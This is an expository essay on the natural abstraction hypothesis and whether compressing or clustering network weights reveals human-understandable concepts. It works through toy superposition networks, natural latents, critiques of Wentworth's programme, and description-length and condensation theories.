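# Natural abstractions in neural network weights: do compression and clustering reveal structure people can understand?

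## What does the hypothesis claim about a trained network?

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that the physical world allows only a limited set of useful summaries, or concepts, and that very different learners, including human brains and artificial neural networks, settle on roughly the same ones. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), gave the hypothesis its usual form in 2021.

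A training procedure adjusts up to many billions of numbers in a neural network until the network performs well. Its developers can read every one of those numbers without knowing what any of them is for. If networks and people share concepts, the numbers might contain parts that people would recognise, and shrinking the network or sorting its pieces into groups might reveal those parts. These possibilities depend on assumptions that go well beyond Wentworth's hypothesis, and a very small network is enough to show where those assumptions come in.

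### A network with six weights

Suppose a network has to name which of three lamps is lit: red, green or blue. It has three inputs, two internal units and three outputs. Each lamp connects to both units, and each connection has a weight, a number set by training that determines how strongly the lamp affects the unit. When a lamp is lit, each unit's value equals the weight on its connection to that lamp. These values, called activations, change with the input, while the weights stay the same. Here are two versions of the network.

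| Lamp | Network A, unit 1 | Network A, unit 2 | Network B, unit 1 | Network B, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| green | −0.50 | 0.87 | −0.97 | 0.26 |
| blue | −0.50 | −0.87 | 0.26 | −0.97 |

The network produces an answer by using the same weights in reverse. For each colour, it multiplies the two activations by that colour's two weights, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero (called ReLU). In network A, the red lamp gives activations of 1 and 0. The totals are 1 for red and −0.5 for each of the other two colours, which ReLU turns into 1, 0 and 0.

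A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, often as a direction in the space of activations. The features here are the three colours, and their directions are three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Storing three features in two units is an example of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by letting features share units. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses much the same example, with three colours in two dimensions. Sharing causes interference when more than one lamp is lit, so the scheme works only because that seldom happens. When red and green are both lit, the network outputs each at half strength. When all three are lit, the arrows cancel and the output is the same as when none are.

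Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks of this kind to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it represented four, in opposite pairs. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Whether features packed this way count as stored depends on how they are decoded, so Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, include the decoder in their definition of superposition. The features' directions must overlap, and a single decoder of a stated type must recover every feature to a stated accuracy. The type matters a lot because, for two features on one unit, a purely linear decoder leaves at least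 half the variance of each unexplained, while a decoder with a ReLU comes close to perfect as the features grow rarer.

Network B is network A with the arrows turned by 45 degrees. The two networks produce identical outputs, but unit 2 plays no part in red in network A, while both units take part in every colour in network B. Elhage and colleagues point out that the choice of axes matters only where the architecture treats the axes specially, for instance by applying a ReLU to each unit separately. Many layers in real networks do this, but the internal units of the lamp network do not. Neither does the main channel that carries information between the layers of a transformer, the design behind today's language models.

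A circuit is a small set of units and connections said to carry out one behaviour, such as the route from the green lamp through both units to the green output. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced circuits in InceptionV1, an image classifier, and found a car detector built from detectors for windows and wheels. They also found a unit that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such units make circuits hard to read because, if a unit with five meanings feeds another with five, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

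Ablation means removing or replacing a part to see what changes in the output. Cross-entropy loss and KL divergence are two ways to measure that change. Cross-entropy loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the right answer. For a language model, the right answer is the next token, a word or piece of a word. Suppose the lamp network triples its three readings and converts them to probabilities by the standard formula, the exponential of each divided by the sum of all three exponentials. When the green lamp is lit, the network then gives "green" a probability of 91 per cent, and the loss is 0.09. Setting unit 2 of network A to zero leaves the output for red unchanged, but for the green lamp, "green" and "blue" each get 40 per cent and the loss rises to 0.91. KL divergence compares the two sets of probabilities directly, without using a right answer.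 It is the sum of *P* ln(*P*/*Q*) over the possible outputs, where *P* is the probability from the intact network and *Q* is the probability from the ablated one. Here it is zero for red and about 0.57 for green. Researchers often want both measures because two networks can have the same average loss and still give different probabilities on individual inputs.

### The hypothesis in three parts

Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims. The first, abstractability, is that for most physical systems the information that matters far away is much lower-dimensional than the system itself. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but anyone predicting the rest of the gearbox needs only one number, the gear's angle of rotation. The second, human-compatibility, is that these low-dimensional summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. The third, convergence,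 is that a wide variety of learners arrive at approximately the same summaries and use them. Later work restates the summaries as natural latents, which are variables that account for what two parts of the world have in common and that a learner can estimate from either part alone.

Convergence is a claim about internal structure, so two systems that gave the same answer to every question would still not have converged if they reached those answers by different means. Olah and colleagues proposed a similar claim for neural networks alone, that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. They named this claim universality and called it speculative.

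Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions of a feature: any function of the input, a property that people can understand, or a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a unit. The second definition makes every feature a human concept, so human-compatibility becomes true by stipulation. They preferred the third, partly because a network might discover properties that people do not yet understand.

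### From shared concepts to readable weights

None of the three parts of the hypothesis is about weights. Expecting compressed or clustered weights to be understandable requires further assumptions, and any of these could be false even if the earlier ones are true.

1. Shared concepts exist. The world has short summaries, and people think in them. In a world of well-encrypted messages this would be false, because without the key no short summary of a message helps anyone predict its contents.
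2. Networks learn those concepts. People recognise an elephant by its shape, and shape is a perfectly good summary, but image classifiers have leaned on the texture of the hide instead. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite this case, along with classifiers that identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them.
3. The concepts leave separable parts in the weights. The lamp network has learned all three colours, yet it cannot have a red unit, a green unit and a blue unit, because it has only two units. (Its weights do fall into three pairs, one per colour, so a lot hangs on what one accepts as a part.)
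4. Compression or clustering finds those parts. Delete the two smallest non-zero weights from network A and a neat division appears: unit 1 deals with red alone, and unit 2 tells green from blue. Do the same to network B, and red stays on both units while green keeps only the first and blue only the second. The two networks computed exactly the same thing before the deletions, and both still name every lamp afterwards. The difference in the result comes from the choice of axes.
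5. People can recognise what the parts do. AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, might rely on some chemical regularity that no chemist has described. A method could isolate the part responsible, and nobody would know what they were looking at.

"Recognise" in the last step has to be read broadly. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues unexpectedly found units that respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and coarse detail on the other. The explanation was simple, since this contrast helps to find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. More strangely, a small transformer trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) used a Fourier transform, a method based on waves, where a person would simply carry. Sharkey and colleagues recount that researchers worked this out only in retrospect. People can understand both mechanisms, though neither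 is what they would have thought of first. A readable part is therefore weaker evidence for human-compatibility than it seems.

The chain also limits what an experiment on weights can show about the hypothesis. If clustering a network yields nothing readable, the network may still have learned all human concepts and stored them in a form the method cannot separate. Readable parts would be some support for shared concepts, but most networks learn from text people wrote and photographs people took. They could have picked up human categories from that data even if those categories are not natural in Wentworth's sense.

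### Several meanings of compression and clustering

Both words cover several operations, and a result about one of them need not carry over to the others.

Compression can mean keeping fewer weights, as pruning does by setting some to zero. It can also mean using fewer bits, for instance by rounding each weight to one of four values, which leaves every connection in place. A third kind lowers the rank of a weight matrix, which is the number of independent directions it passes on, and a fourth finds a shorter explanation. For the lamp network, "three arrows, 120 degrees apart, read back by projection" generates all the weights once someone picks a starting angle. Networks A and B have the same rank and the same explanation, but A has five non-zero weights and B has six. Reducing network A from rank two to rank one by dropping its second unit still separates red from the other colours but no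 longer separates green from blue. Dropping a different direction would merge different colours, and there is no basis in the weights for choosing one, since the two directions are equally strong.

"Compression" can also refer to something the network itself does during training. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses the word for packing many features into few units. This probably makes individual units harder to read, and compressing the weights afterward may make the problem worse by adding interference between features.

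Clustering methods differ in what they group. One method groups units by their connections, so that weights are strong within groups and weak between them. Clusterability measures how well a network divides in this way. Another groups units that are active on the same inputs. These two methods can give different groups, because two units in the same layer of a simple layered network have no connection to each other, yet both may respond to dogs. A third method groups inputs by the activations they produce, which gives sets of pictures or sentences but does not show which weights were responsible. The most recent approach splits the weights into components, then groups the components that the network needs on the same inputs. Only the first method uses the weights alone, while the others depend on the data that someone chose to run through the network.

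### When is a part understandable?

It is easy to come up with a plausible description of what part of a network does. Sharkey and colleagues note that the inputs that most strongly activate an arbitrary direction in activation space often seem to share a sensible theme. They also describe a case in which annotators gave the same directions in BERT, an early language model, very different meanings depending on which collection of text the examples came from. Researchers therefore require a description to predict new cases. In one common version of this test, a language model writes a description from examples. It then receives new passages with certain words marked and has to judge, from the description alone, which marks are in the right places. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) used this version for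 most of its scores.

A successful prediction of this kind shows that a description matches when a part is active, but not that the network uses the part, as Shi and colleagues stress. Ablating the part can test whether the network uses it, if the researcher states the expected effect beforehand. For example, if unit 2 separates green from blue, then without it the network should confuse those two colors but still get red right, which is what happens in network A. A rise in loss alone would show only that the unit matters. Even a confirmed prediction needs careful interpretation, because ablation can put a network into states that never occurred in training, where it may behave oddly for reasons unrelated to the part.

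The underlying question is whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what the network itself computes and not just something that gives the same answers. The evidence for the curve detectors in InceptionV1 is unusually strong. Olah and colleagues offered seven lines of evidence, including the detectors' responses to artificial images of curves and to rotated photographs, how later units use the detectors, and a replacement circuit, with weights set by hand, that largely reproduced the original detectors.

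The remaining test is comparison with random controls, and some popular methods have done poorly on it. Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few directions drawn from a long list, on language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of the same models with random weights. In the larger models, descriptions of what the directions respond to scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained originals. A control that replaced each word with fresh noise scored near chance, so the test does not give high scores to everything. The scores seem to have partly reflected a property of the text. In the random copies, directions tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, which is easy to describe correctly, while in the trained models the directions in deeper layers responded to a wider range.

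Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and instead held parts of the autoencoder at or near random starting values. The constrained autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's behaviour. One of these controls is less random than it sounds, because it lets each direction drift until its cosine similarity with its starting point falls to 0.8. A direction can then reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a real feature, which is high in a space of thousands of dimensions. The paper's synthetic experiment avoids this problem because it used data built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, so recovery could be checked directly. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four autoencoder designs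 explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features.

These controls are all for directions in activations. The equivalent controls for groups of weights would be to compare them with random groups of the same sizes, and to run the same clustering method on a network with shuffled weights.

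## Why would different learners settle on the same concepts?

Wentworth's case for convergence starts with a physical example, a box of balls that bounce around without losing energy. A tiny error in the starting positions grows with every collision, until no observer can predict where any ball is. An observer can still know the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box. Any learner predicting how the box affects its surroundings has to use those facts, because nothing else about the starting state is still available. Wentworth expects most physical systems to behave like this, with noise and chaos wiping out nearly all the detail between one place and another far away. Learners with different designs and purposes would then have the same few useful facts to work with.

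### What survives at a distance

Wentworth's telephone theorem makes part of this precise. It concerns a series of layers around a system, where each layer receives information about the system only through the layer before it. The amount of information about the system can never rise from one layer to the next, and it cannot fall below zero, so it must level off. After that, each layer carries practically the same information about the system as the one before it.

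The theorem doesn't limit how much information can travel far. In a long 2023 critique of Wentworth's programme, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner pointed out that the theorem also holds for layers that copy everything perfectly, in which case the surviving "summary" is the whole system. The claim that the summary is small in our universe needs separate evidence. Wentworth agreed that he had overstated what he had proved, because he had relied on intuitions from physics to infer that only a small amount of information survives intact.

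He tested the claim by simulating random networks of variables, each influencing its neighbours with some noise, and measuring how two distant regions of 110 variables varied together. About three to ten dimensions captured the connection, depending on how one counts. The result supports abstractability, at least for systems this simple. It can't test human-compatibility, because people have no concepts for the parts of a random network.

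Chan, Lang and Jenner also objected to the theorem's use of infinite distances. A gear's rotation matters to someone standing a metre away but not to someone in another galaxy, so the concepts people use must belong to intermediate distances, which a theorem about the infinite limit does not cover. Wentworth accepted this too, and added that the finite case had turned out harder than he expected.

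### Are natural abstractions discrete?

A learner could form endlessly many concepts from even a few facts. Given a gear's rotation speed and temperature, it could in principle track speed times temperature, speed squared times temperature, or any of a continuum of other combinations. Wentworth claims that the set of natural abstractions is approximately discrete. A mind may lack the concept of a tree, but no other natural abstraction is arbitrarily close to "tree". He argues that people can usually learn a word from a few examples, which would be impossible if they had to choose among all conceivable groupings of things.

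One reader of Wentworth's work doubted that different learners would settle on the same concepts. The reader argued that slightly different values, senses or training should give slightly different concepts, just as a slightly different palette gives a slightly different compressed image. Wentworth answered with an example from clustering. Suppose points on a page form six clumps, in two rows of three. One algorithm finds the six clumps, another finds the two rows, and a third finds the three columns. Algorithms may draw the exact boundaries slightly differently, but there is no continuous range of answers from six groups to one.

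This works if the clumps are well separated, and whether the world is like that is an empirical question. Even in the example, two learners could choose different natural groupings, because six groups, two rows and three columns are all sensible answers.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell have since restated the theory in a form that needs no infinite distances. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both models cover two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each also contains latent variables, which are quantities that the agent never observes directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Alice's latent, Λ, is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

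- Mediation: given the value of Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so learning one is no further help in predicting the other.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

Temperature is the standard example. If a gas is in equilibrium, a thermometer in either of two well-separated chunks gives the temperature of both. Someone who knows that temperature can learn nothing more about the molecules in one chunk by examining those in the other.

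Real cases meet the conditions only approximately, so each condition has an error measured in bits:

- Mediation error: KL( P[Λ, X₁, X₂] ‖ P[Λ] · P[X₁|Λ] · P[X₂|Λ] ) ≤ ε_med
- Redundancy error: H(Λ|X₁) ≤ ε_red and H(Λ|X₂) ≤ ε_red

The first line uses KL divergence to compare the actual probabilities with those that would hold if Λ accounted for the whole connection between X₁ and X₂. In the second, H(Λ|X₁) is conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about Λ that remains once X₁ is known. Both use base-2 logarithms, so the units are bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

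Many pairs of variables have no natural latent. Suppose half of all days are wet and tomorrow's weather matches today's 90 per cent of the time. If Λ is today's weather, mediation is perfect, but tomorrow's weather leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about Λ. A constant Λ gives perfect redundancy but leaves 0.53 bits of shared information between the two days unexplained. No other choice brings both errors close to zero. An exact natural latent exists only if each variable alone determines the same quantity, and that quantity accounts for all the dependence between them.

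### The translation theorem

Call Bob's latent M. The theorem assumes that M also mediates between X₁ and X₂, and that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe there. They may disagree about the rest of the world. If Λ is a natural latent, it follows that M determines Λ, however strange Bob's model is otherwise. When all the conditions hold exactly, the reasoning is short:

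1. By redundancy, Alice can compute Λ from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and the two answers always agree.
2. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent for any given value of M.
3. The two answers are therefore also independent for any given value of M, since each depends on only one of the two parts.
4. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither of them varies. Each value of M therefore allows just one value of Λ.

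If the conditions hold only approximately, someone who knows M has at most ε_med + 2ε_red of uncertainty left about Λ, where ε_med is the mediation error of M.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob could use a copy of X₁ as his latent, because anyone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about it from X₂. He could equally use a copy of X₂. To be computable from whatever latent Bob uses, Alice's latent must therefore be computable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

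If M is also a natural latent, each latent determines the other. A given pair X₁ and X₂ therefore has, in effect, one natural latent, and Alice and Bob both have it. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* gives the approximate version of this uniqueness result.

The theorem has no training in it, so it cannot show that learners will come to use natural latents. For that, Wentworth and Lorell offer an intuition. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so a system that predicts one part of the world from another with limited capacity in between should tend to represent it. It is also the largest variable that either part alone determines, so a system that must cope with unreliable inputs should tend to track it. Both suggestions are reasonable, but a proof would have to consider how much data and computation it takes to learn such a variable, and the theory does not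 yet do that. (Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation approaches shared concepts from another side, through short descriptions.)

The argument relies heavily on the assumption that Alice and Bob agree on predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that approximate agreement is not enough to give approximately the same latents. For example, Alice and Bob might be predicting two files of a million random bits each. Alice is almost sure that the second is a copy of the first, Bob is almost sure that the files are unrelated, and each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. The KL divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits, yet Alice has a natural latent of a million bits, the shared content of the files, while Bob's is empty.

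Fifty bits is small compared with a million, but it is a large disagreement, because each agent gives the other's view less than one chance in 10¹⁴. Perhaps concepts should be sensitive to differences this small, since a single decisive experiment may contain few bits and still rightly change how scientists divide up a system. But no trained network matches human predictions exactly, and a small average difference in predictions doesn't establish whether the network and humans share latents.

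### A die and a neural network

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* applies the theorem to a neural network. Alice and Bob both predict a long series of numbers from one to six. Alice treats the numbers as rolls of one biased die, and her model has a latent for the bias, which is the probability of each face. Bob uses a large neural network whose internals nobody understands, but his predictions agree with Alice's. Given the bias, the first 100 numbers (X₁) don't help further in predicting the next 100 (X₂), and the bias can be estimated fairly well from either batch.

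Suppose a researcher looks for structure in the network's activations. If a set of activations mediates between the batches, it must encode the bias, possibly along with other things. If the researcher can estimate a set of activations from either batch alone, the bias determines those activations, though they may encode only part of it, such as how often a one or a two comes up. Activations with both properties are equivalent to what Alice calls the bias.

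The conclusion from mediation alone may mean only that the network has read its input. A network that reads the first 100 numbers has a copy of them in its earliest layer. That copy mediates, and it encodes the bias in the sense that anyone could estimate the bias by counting the sixes. The conclusion about activations with both properties is more informative because it rules out such a copy, which nobody could estimate from the second batch.

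In 100 rolls, a fair die gives 16.7 sixes on average, with a standard deviation of 3.7, so an estimate of the chance of a six is typically off by nearly 4 percentage points. Reducing the error to 1 point takes about 1,400 rolls. The exact bias therefore fails the redundancy condition, since neither batch is enough to estimate its later decimal places. A coarser variable, such as the type of die, can pass. If the die comes from a factory that makes only fair dice and dice that land on six half the time, either batch is enough to identify the type with less than one error in a thousand.

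Wentworth and Lorell calculate a similar case with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. They ask whether heads or tails has the majority in one of two batches of 1,000 flips. Someone who has seen only the other batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the answer, nearly all of it from coins within about 3 percentage points of fair. Since the coin's bias mediates perfectly between the batches, the theorem implies that someone who knows the bias has at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority. With batches of 100 flips, these figures would be about three times as large, because precision grows with the square root of the number of flips.

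An earlier version of the paper, from March 2025, had a looser redundancy condition, which required only that dropping either part lose no information about the latent. This suits an exact bias better, but it allows two natural latents to differ by irrelevant noise, since adding an unrelated coin toss to a natural latent gives another one. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that wherever a latent of the looser kind exists, one of the stricter kind exists too, with a comparable error. Their first proof contained a step they could not repair, and an update to *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* announced a new proof a year later.

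All of this concerns activations, and the theorem places no condition on how the weights that produce them are laid out.

### Simplifying a network and knowing what it is about

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* also separates two kinds of interpretability. The "conceptually easy" kind reduces a network to a simpler equivalent circuit. The "conceptually harder" kind maps things inside the network to the things outside it that they represent. In the die example, a researcher doing the easy kind might discover that part of the network adds up one sort of input and divides by 100. The researcher would need the harder kind to recognise the result as the die's chance of landing on six.

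Wentworth and Lorell think that most of the value for alignment lies in the second kind. People care about friends, trees and pantomimes, all of which are latent variables in human models of the world. To respect what people care about, an AI system needs internal counterparts of these things, and anyone checking the system needs to find them. Compressing or clustering weights belongs to the easy kind, so on this view it could succeed completely without doing the more important work.

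Chan, Lang and Jenner thought the two jobs were harder to separate. Researchers usually understand a network's inputs, so they can test ideas about what its internal activations mean by seeing how the network transforms those inputs. The work on InceptionV1 had used circuits this way. Wentworth replied that a neural network is already a circuit with inputs that people understand, so if that were enough, there would be nothing left to interpret. He thought the method had worked for small, simple cases such as edge detectors and modular addition, but broke down in the later layers of image classifiers. One of the critics agreed with him about the breakdown, though not necessarily about what to do next.

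Natural latents also differ from everyday concepts. Wentworth concedes that the strict redundancy condition is wrong for most everyday concepts. For example, no single atom of a dog reveals that it belongs to a dog, and no single object in a group of three unrelated objects reveals that there are three. He and Lorell expect to build concepts like "car" and "tree" from several latents with different conditions, but the translation theorem does not cover those structures yet.

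### Culture, tasks and values

People have very similar brains but still divide up the world differently. Traditional navigators in the Pacific track a voyage by imagining a third island, besides the two they are sailing between, and following how it moves against the stars. Some anthropologists thought this island was an emergency refuge, which made little sense because it sometimes does not exist. The navigators, in turn, had great trouble with maps drawn from above. Both groups were crossing the same sea, so the environment alone does not seem to have determined their concepts. Justice may be a stronger example, because the concept probably depends on human social instincts in a way that "tree" does not.

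Wentworth argues that a mind's data and values affect which natural abstractions it uses, but not which ones are available. People who have never seen snow lack the concept, but pick it up quickly when they encounter it. An alien with no interest in the Earth's surface would have no concept of trees, but could acquire one. He also distinguishes concepts from their definitions. American law once held that a landowner owned everything above the land without limit, until the aeroplane forced a change. He thinks the underlying concept stayed the same and the lawyers had defined it poorly.

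This reply saves the hypothesis but weakens it. If any disagreement between two learners can count as a different choice from the same set of natural abstractions, only the claim that these abstractions are discrete keeps the set from including everything, and no theorem supports that claim. The reply still leaves one testable prediction, that a learner who meets a new natural abstraction in its proper setting should grasp it from a few examples. The anthropologists' long confusion is some evidence against this prediction, although they did eventually understand.

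Wentworth is more confident about some concepts than others. He once put the probability that the hypothesis is true *and* that the things people care about are natural abstractions at about 70 per cent, and later raised it to at least 85 per cent. He is less sure about human values themselves, mainly because of differences between cultures. Other people have had little chance to check these figures. Chan, Lang and Jenner complained in 2023 that there had been no major experiment almost two years after the project's launch. By then Wentworth had tried to compute natural abstractions in two systems, but had not written up either attempt. He said the attempt in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world, basically failed, and the one in a network that generates images worked quite well.

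### The right variables in the wrong form

The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob divide what they observe into the same X₁ and X₂. In an example from Chan, Lang and Jenner, two particles are always either both to the left of some point or both to the right, so the position of each one reveals which side both are on. But a physicist could instead describe the pair by their centre of mass and the distance between them, and those two numbers may share no information. Wentworth replied that physical influence is local, which strongly favours descriptions that keep distant places separate. His critics doubted that this settles the question, since physicists routinely use centres of mass.

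The most serious objection for anyone hoping to read weights is that information can be present in a useless form. Chan, Lang and Jenner illustrate this with a one-way function from cryptography that scrambles a message. The scrambled version contains all the information in the original, but no one can feasibly recover the original from it. The two versions are equivalent under a theorem about information. So are networks A and B of the lamp example, although deleting their smallest weights leaves different pieces. Wentworth agreed that his results ignored how a mind encodes its abstractions and said he had made that problem his main work.

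A reader had raised the same worry about trained networks in a discussion of "The Pragmascope Idea", Wentworth's proposal for an instrument that would detect abstractions. The reader argued that the hypothesis may guarantee that a network has absorbed the patterns in its data, but that the only sure way to get them out again is to run the network. Wentworth accepted most of this but disagreed on one point, because he had arguments that natural abstractions take a fairly simple mathematical form, the exponential family, which includes the bell curve. By the time of the 2023 critique, he had found that his proof was wrong and thought there was an 80 per cent chance that the statement itself was false.

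## Does a shorter description have to be a more understandable one?

A shorter description of a network might reveal its concepts even if the network stores them in an awkward form. A file shrinks only if it contains regularities, so a much shorter description has to express a regularity somehow. For example, the squares of the first thousand whole numbers take several pages to print, but the phrase "the squares of 1 to 1,000" takes half a line and tells the reader exactly what is on those pages.

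### Paying for the model

The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, turns this observation into a way of choosing between explanations. A sender describes some data D in two parts, first a model M and then whatever the receiver still needs to reconstruct the data from the model. The best model gives the smallest total:

L(D) = L(M) + L(D | M)

Here L is a length in bits. Suppose a bent coin lands heads in 700 of 1,000 flips. Writing each flip as a one or a zero takes 1,000 bits. Stating that the probability of heads is 0.7 takes about five bits, and a code that exploits this imbalance then needs about 881 bits for the flips, for a total of 886. A "model" that contained the whole sequence would leave nothing more to encode but would itself take 1,000 bits, so memorising saves nothing. The shortest of these descriptions includes the probability of heads,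 which is what most people would want to know about the coin.

Algorithmic information theory goes further and uses a programming language as a single code for everything. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and stops. Switching to another language changes this length by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two languages. Researchers can only estimate Kolmogorov complexity, because no procedure can compute it for every string. Such a procedure would have to work out which of the shorter programs run for ever.

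### Do trained weights have shorter descriptions than random ones?

If training writes regularities into the weights, they should end up with lower complexity than the random values they started from. Bakhtiarifard, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Simplification of Neural Networks with Mosaic-of-Motifs*, set out to test this. Their estimate reduces the weights to ones and zeros, cuts the result into small blocks, and adds up a cost for each distinct block *b*:

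K(w) ≈ Σ [ C(b) + log₂ m(b) ]

C(b) is the estimated complexity of the block, found by simulating a very large number of tiny Turing machines (idealised computers) and counting how often they print that block. Simple blocks are printed more often. m(b) is the number of times the block occurs in the weights. Under this formula, a thousand copies of a block take only about ten bits more to describe than one copy.

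Bakhtiarifard and colleagues compared the complexity of 200 pretrained image models of up to 100 million weights with that of the same models before training. They took the reductions they found as evidence that training creates repeated structure. The effect was modest in the three networks they trained from scratch to classify small photographs. The ratio of trained to initial complexity was 0.96 for a simple layered network, 0.90 for a convolutional network called ResNet20, and 1.00 for Tiny-ViT, a small transformer for images.

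The 1.00 may say more about the estimate than about Tiny-ViT. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues warn that the measure becomes uninformative for large networks, and another of their experiments shows how badly it can fail. They trained networks under a constraint, Mosaic-of-Motifs, that builds all the weights from a limited stock of short blocks, or motifs. Anyone can then describe the network by listing the motifs once and stating which motif goes in each position. With *n* weights of *q* bits, divided into *m* blocks of *s* weights each and drawn from *k* motifs, the description takes at most

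k·s·q + m·⌈log₂ k⌉ bits, plus a constant,

instead of *n·q*. With blocks of two weights and one motif for every 20 blocks, Tiny-ViT classified 87.0 per cent of the test photographs correctly, against 86.6 per cent without the constraint, and its description was three times shorter. The complexity estimate for this network was still 1.00. It had missed a threefold regularity that the researchers had put there on purpose.

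A low estimate doesn't mean the network is good, either. Training ResNet20 with only two bits per weight reduced the ratio to 0.02, but it also reduced accuracy to 13 per cent, when guessing would get 10 per cent.

There is good evidence that a network can work well with much simpler weights, but only weak evidence that ordinary training simplifies them. Neither result makes the networks easier to understand. A motif in the constrained Tiny-ViT is just two neighbouring numbers. At every step, the training procedure draws a new set of motifs at random from the network's own blocks, then replaces each block with the nearest motif. There is therefore little reason to expect a motif to stand for anything.

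### Short and unreadable

Some networks have a far shorter description than any list of motifs. For example, one line of code can generate the training set for the transformer that learned modular addition with a Fourier transform. A program containing that line, the training procedure and the random number generator's starting value (its seed) would reproduce every weight exactly, on suitably repeatable hardware. The program would be a few pages long, much shorter than the weights, but it would contain no reference to Fourier transforms. Even an untrained network has very low complexity by the strict definition, because a short program and a seed generate its "random" weights.

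Good compression can also destroy structure that was visible beforehand. Suppose a log records which lamp was lit in the three-lamp network, with all three equally likely. Writing 0 for red, 10 for green and 11 for blue takes 1.67 bits per entry on average. But five entries have only 243 possible sequences, and eight bits can represent 256, so coding entries in groups of five takes only 1.6 bits per entry. In this code, no bit belongs to any one entry, so reading just the third entry requires fetching all eight bits and doing some long division. Larger groups get closer to the theoretical limit of 1.585 bits per entry but take even more work to read.

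Abram Demski's central objection in *Condensation* (2025), his review of a theory by Sam Eisenstat, is that a shorter description need not be more understandable. The shortest program for some data is chosen only for its length, so it may equally be an incomprehensible mess or the beautiful scientific theory that admirers of algorithmic information theory tend to picture. Demski contrasts compression, which packs everything into one dense mass, with what Eisenstat calls condensation, which forms separate droplets.

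### What condensation adds

In *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025), Eisenstat judges a description by how little of it one must read to answer a question. Demski illustrates the theory with an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions, and a clerk fetches every notebook whose tags include any of them. Only the amount of text fetched matters, not the shelf space used or how much the clerk has to think.

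In the mathematical version, the questions are "given" variables X₁, X₂ and so on. The notebooks are latent variables Y_A, where A is the set of questions on the tag. The latents whose tags include a question must together be enough to reconstruct its answer. For a visitor with a set of questions Q, the cost is the conditioned score:

score(Q) = Σ H( Y_A | all Y_B with B ⊋ A ), summed over every A that shares a question with Q

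Each term counts only what a notebook adds to the notebooks with wider tags. For example, a notebook on fluid mechanics doesn't need to explain differential equations if the clerk always brings the notebook on them too.

The score is always at least H(X_Q), the joint entropy of the answers. The notebooks determine the answers, so together they contain at least that much information. The score is at least as large as the information they contain together, because each term leaves out only what a notebook shares with those that have wider tags, so the score includes any other overlap more than once.

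A small example shows what this measures that total length does not. Let X₁ = (G, N₁) and X₂ = (G, N₂), where G consists of three fair coin flips, N₁ and N₂ consist of two each, and all seven flips are independent. There are several ways to store the answers:

| Storage | Total bits | To answer X₁ | To answer X₂ | To answer both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one seven-bit block | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| a full copy of each answer | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
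| G, N₁ and N₂ as separate pieces | 7 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| lowest possible | 7 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

Minimum description length is the same for the block and the three pieces, since both take seven bits. The block could number its 128 possible states in any order, with G scattered across every bit. The pieces do better on the conditioned score because a visitor asking only about X₁ doesn't need N₂. The full copies also do worse than the pieces, but only because visitors may ask about both variables at once. Demski admits that this assumption is hard to justify except by the results it gives. If every visitor had one question, the best policy would be to compress each answer separately, and there would be no shared concepts.

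### When two condensations agree

Eisenstat calls a condensation perfect if its score equals the lower bound for every possible set of questions. Besides reconstructing the answers, its latents have to meet two conditions:

- Anyone can compute a latent from any single answer on its tag. In the example, X₁ alone reveals G, and so does X₂.
- Once the latents with wider tags are known, a latent is independent of all the others, except those whose tags are subsets of its own.

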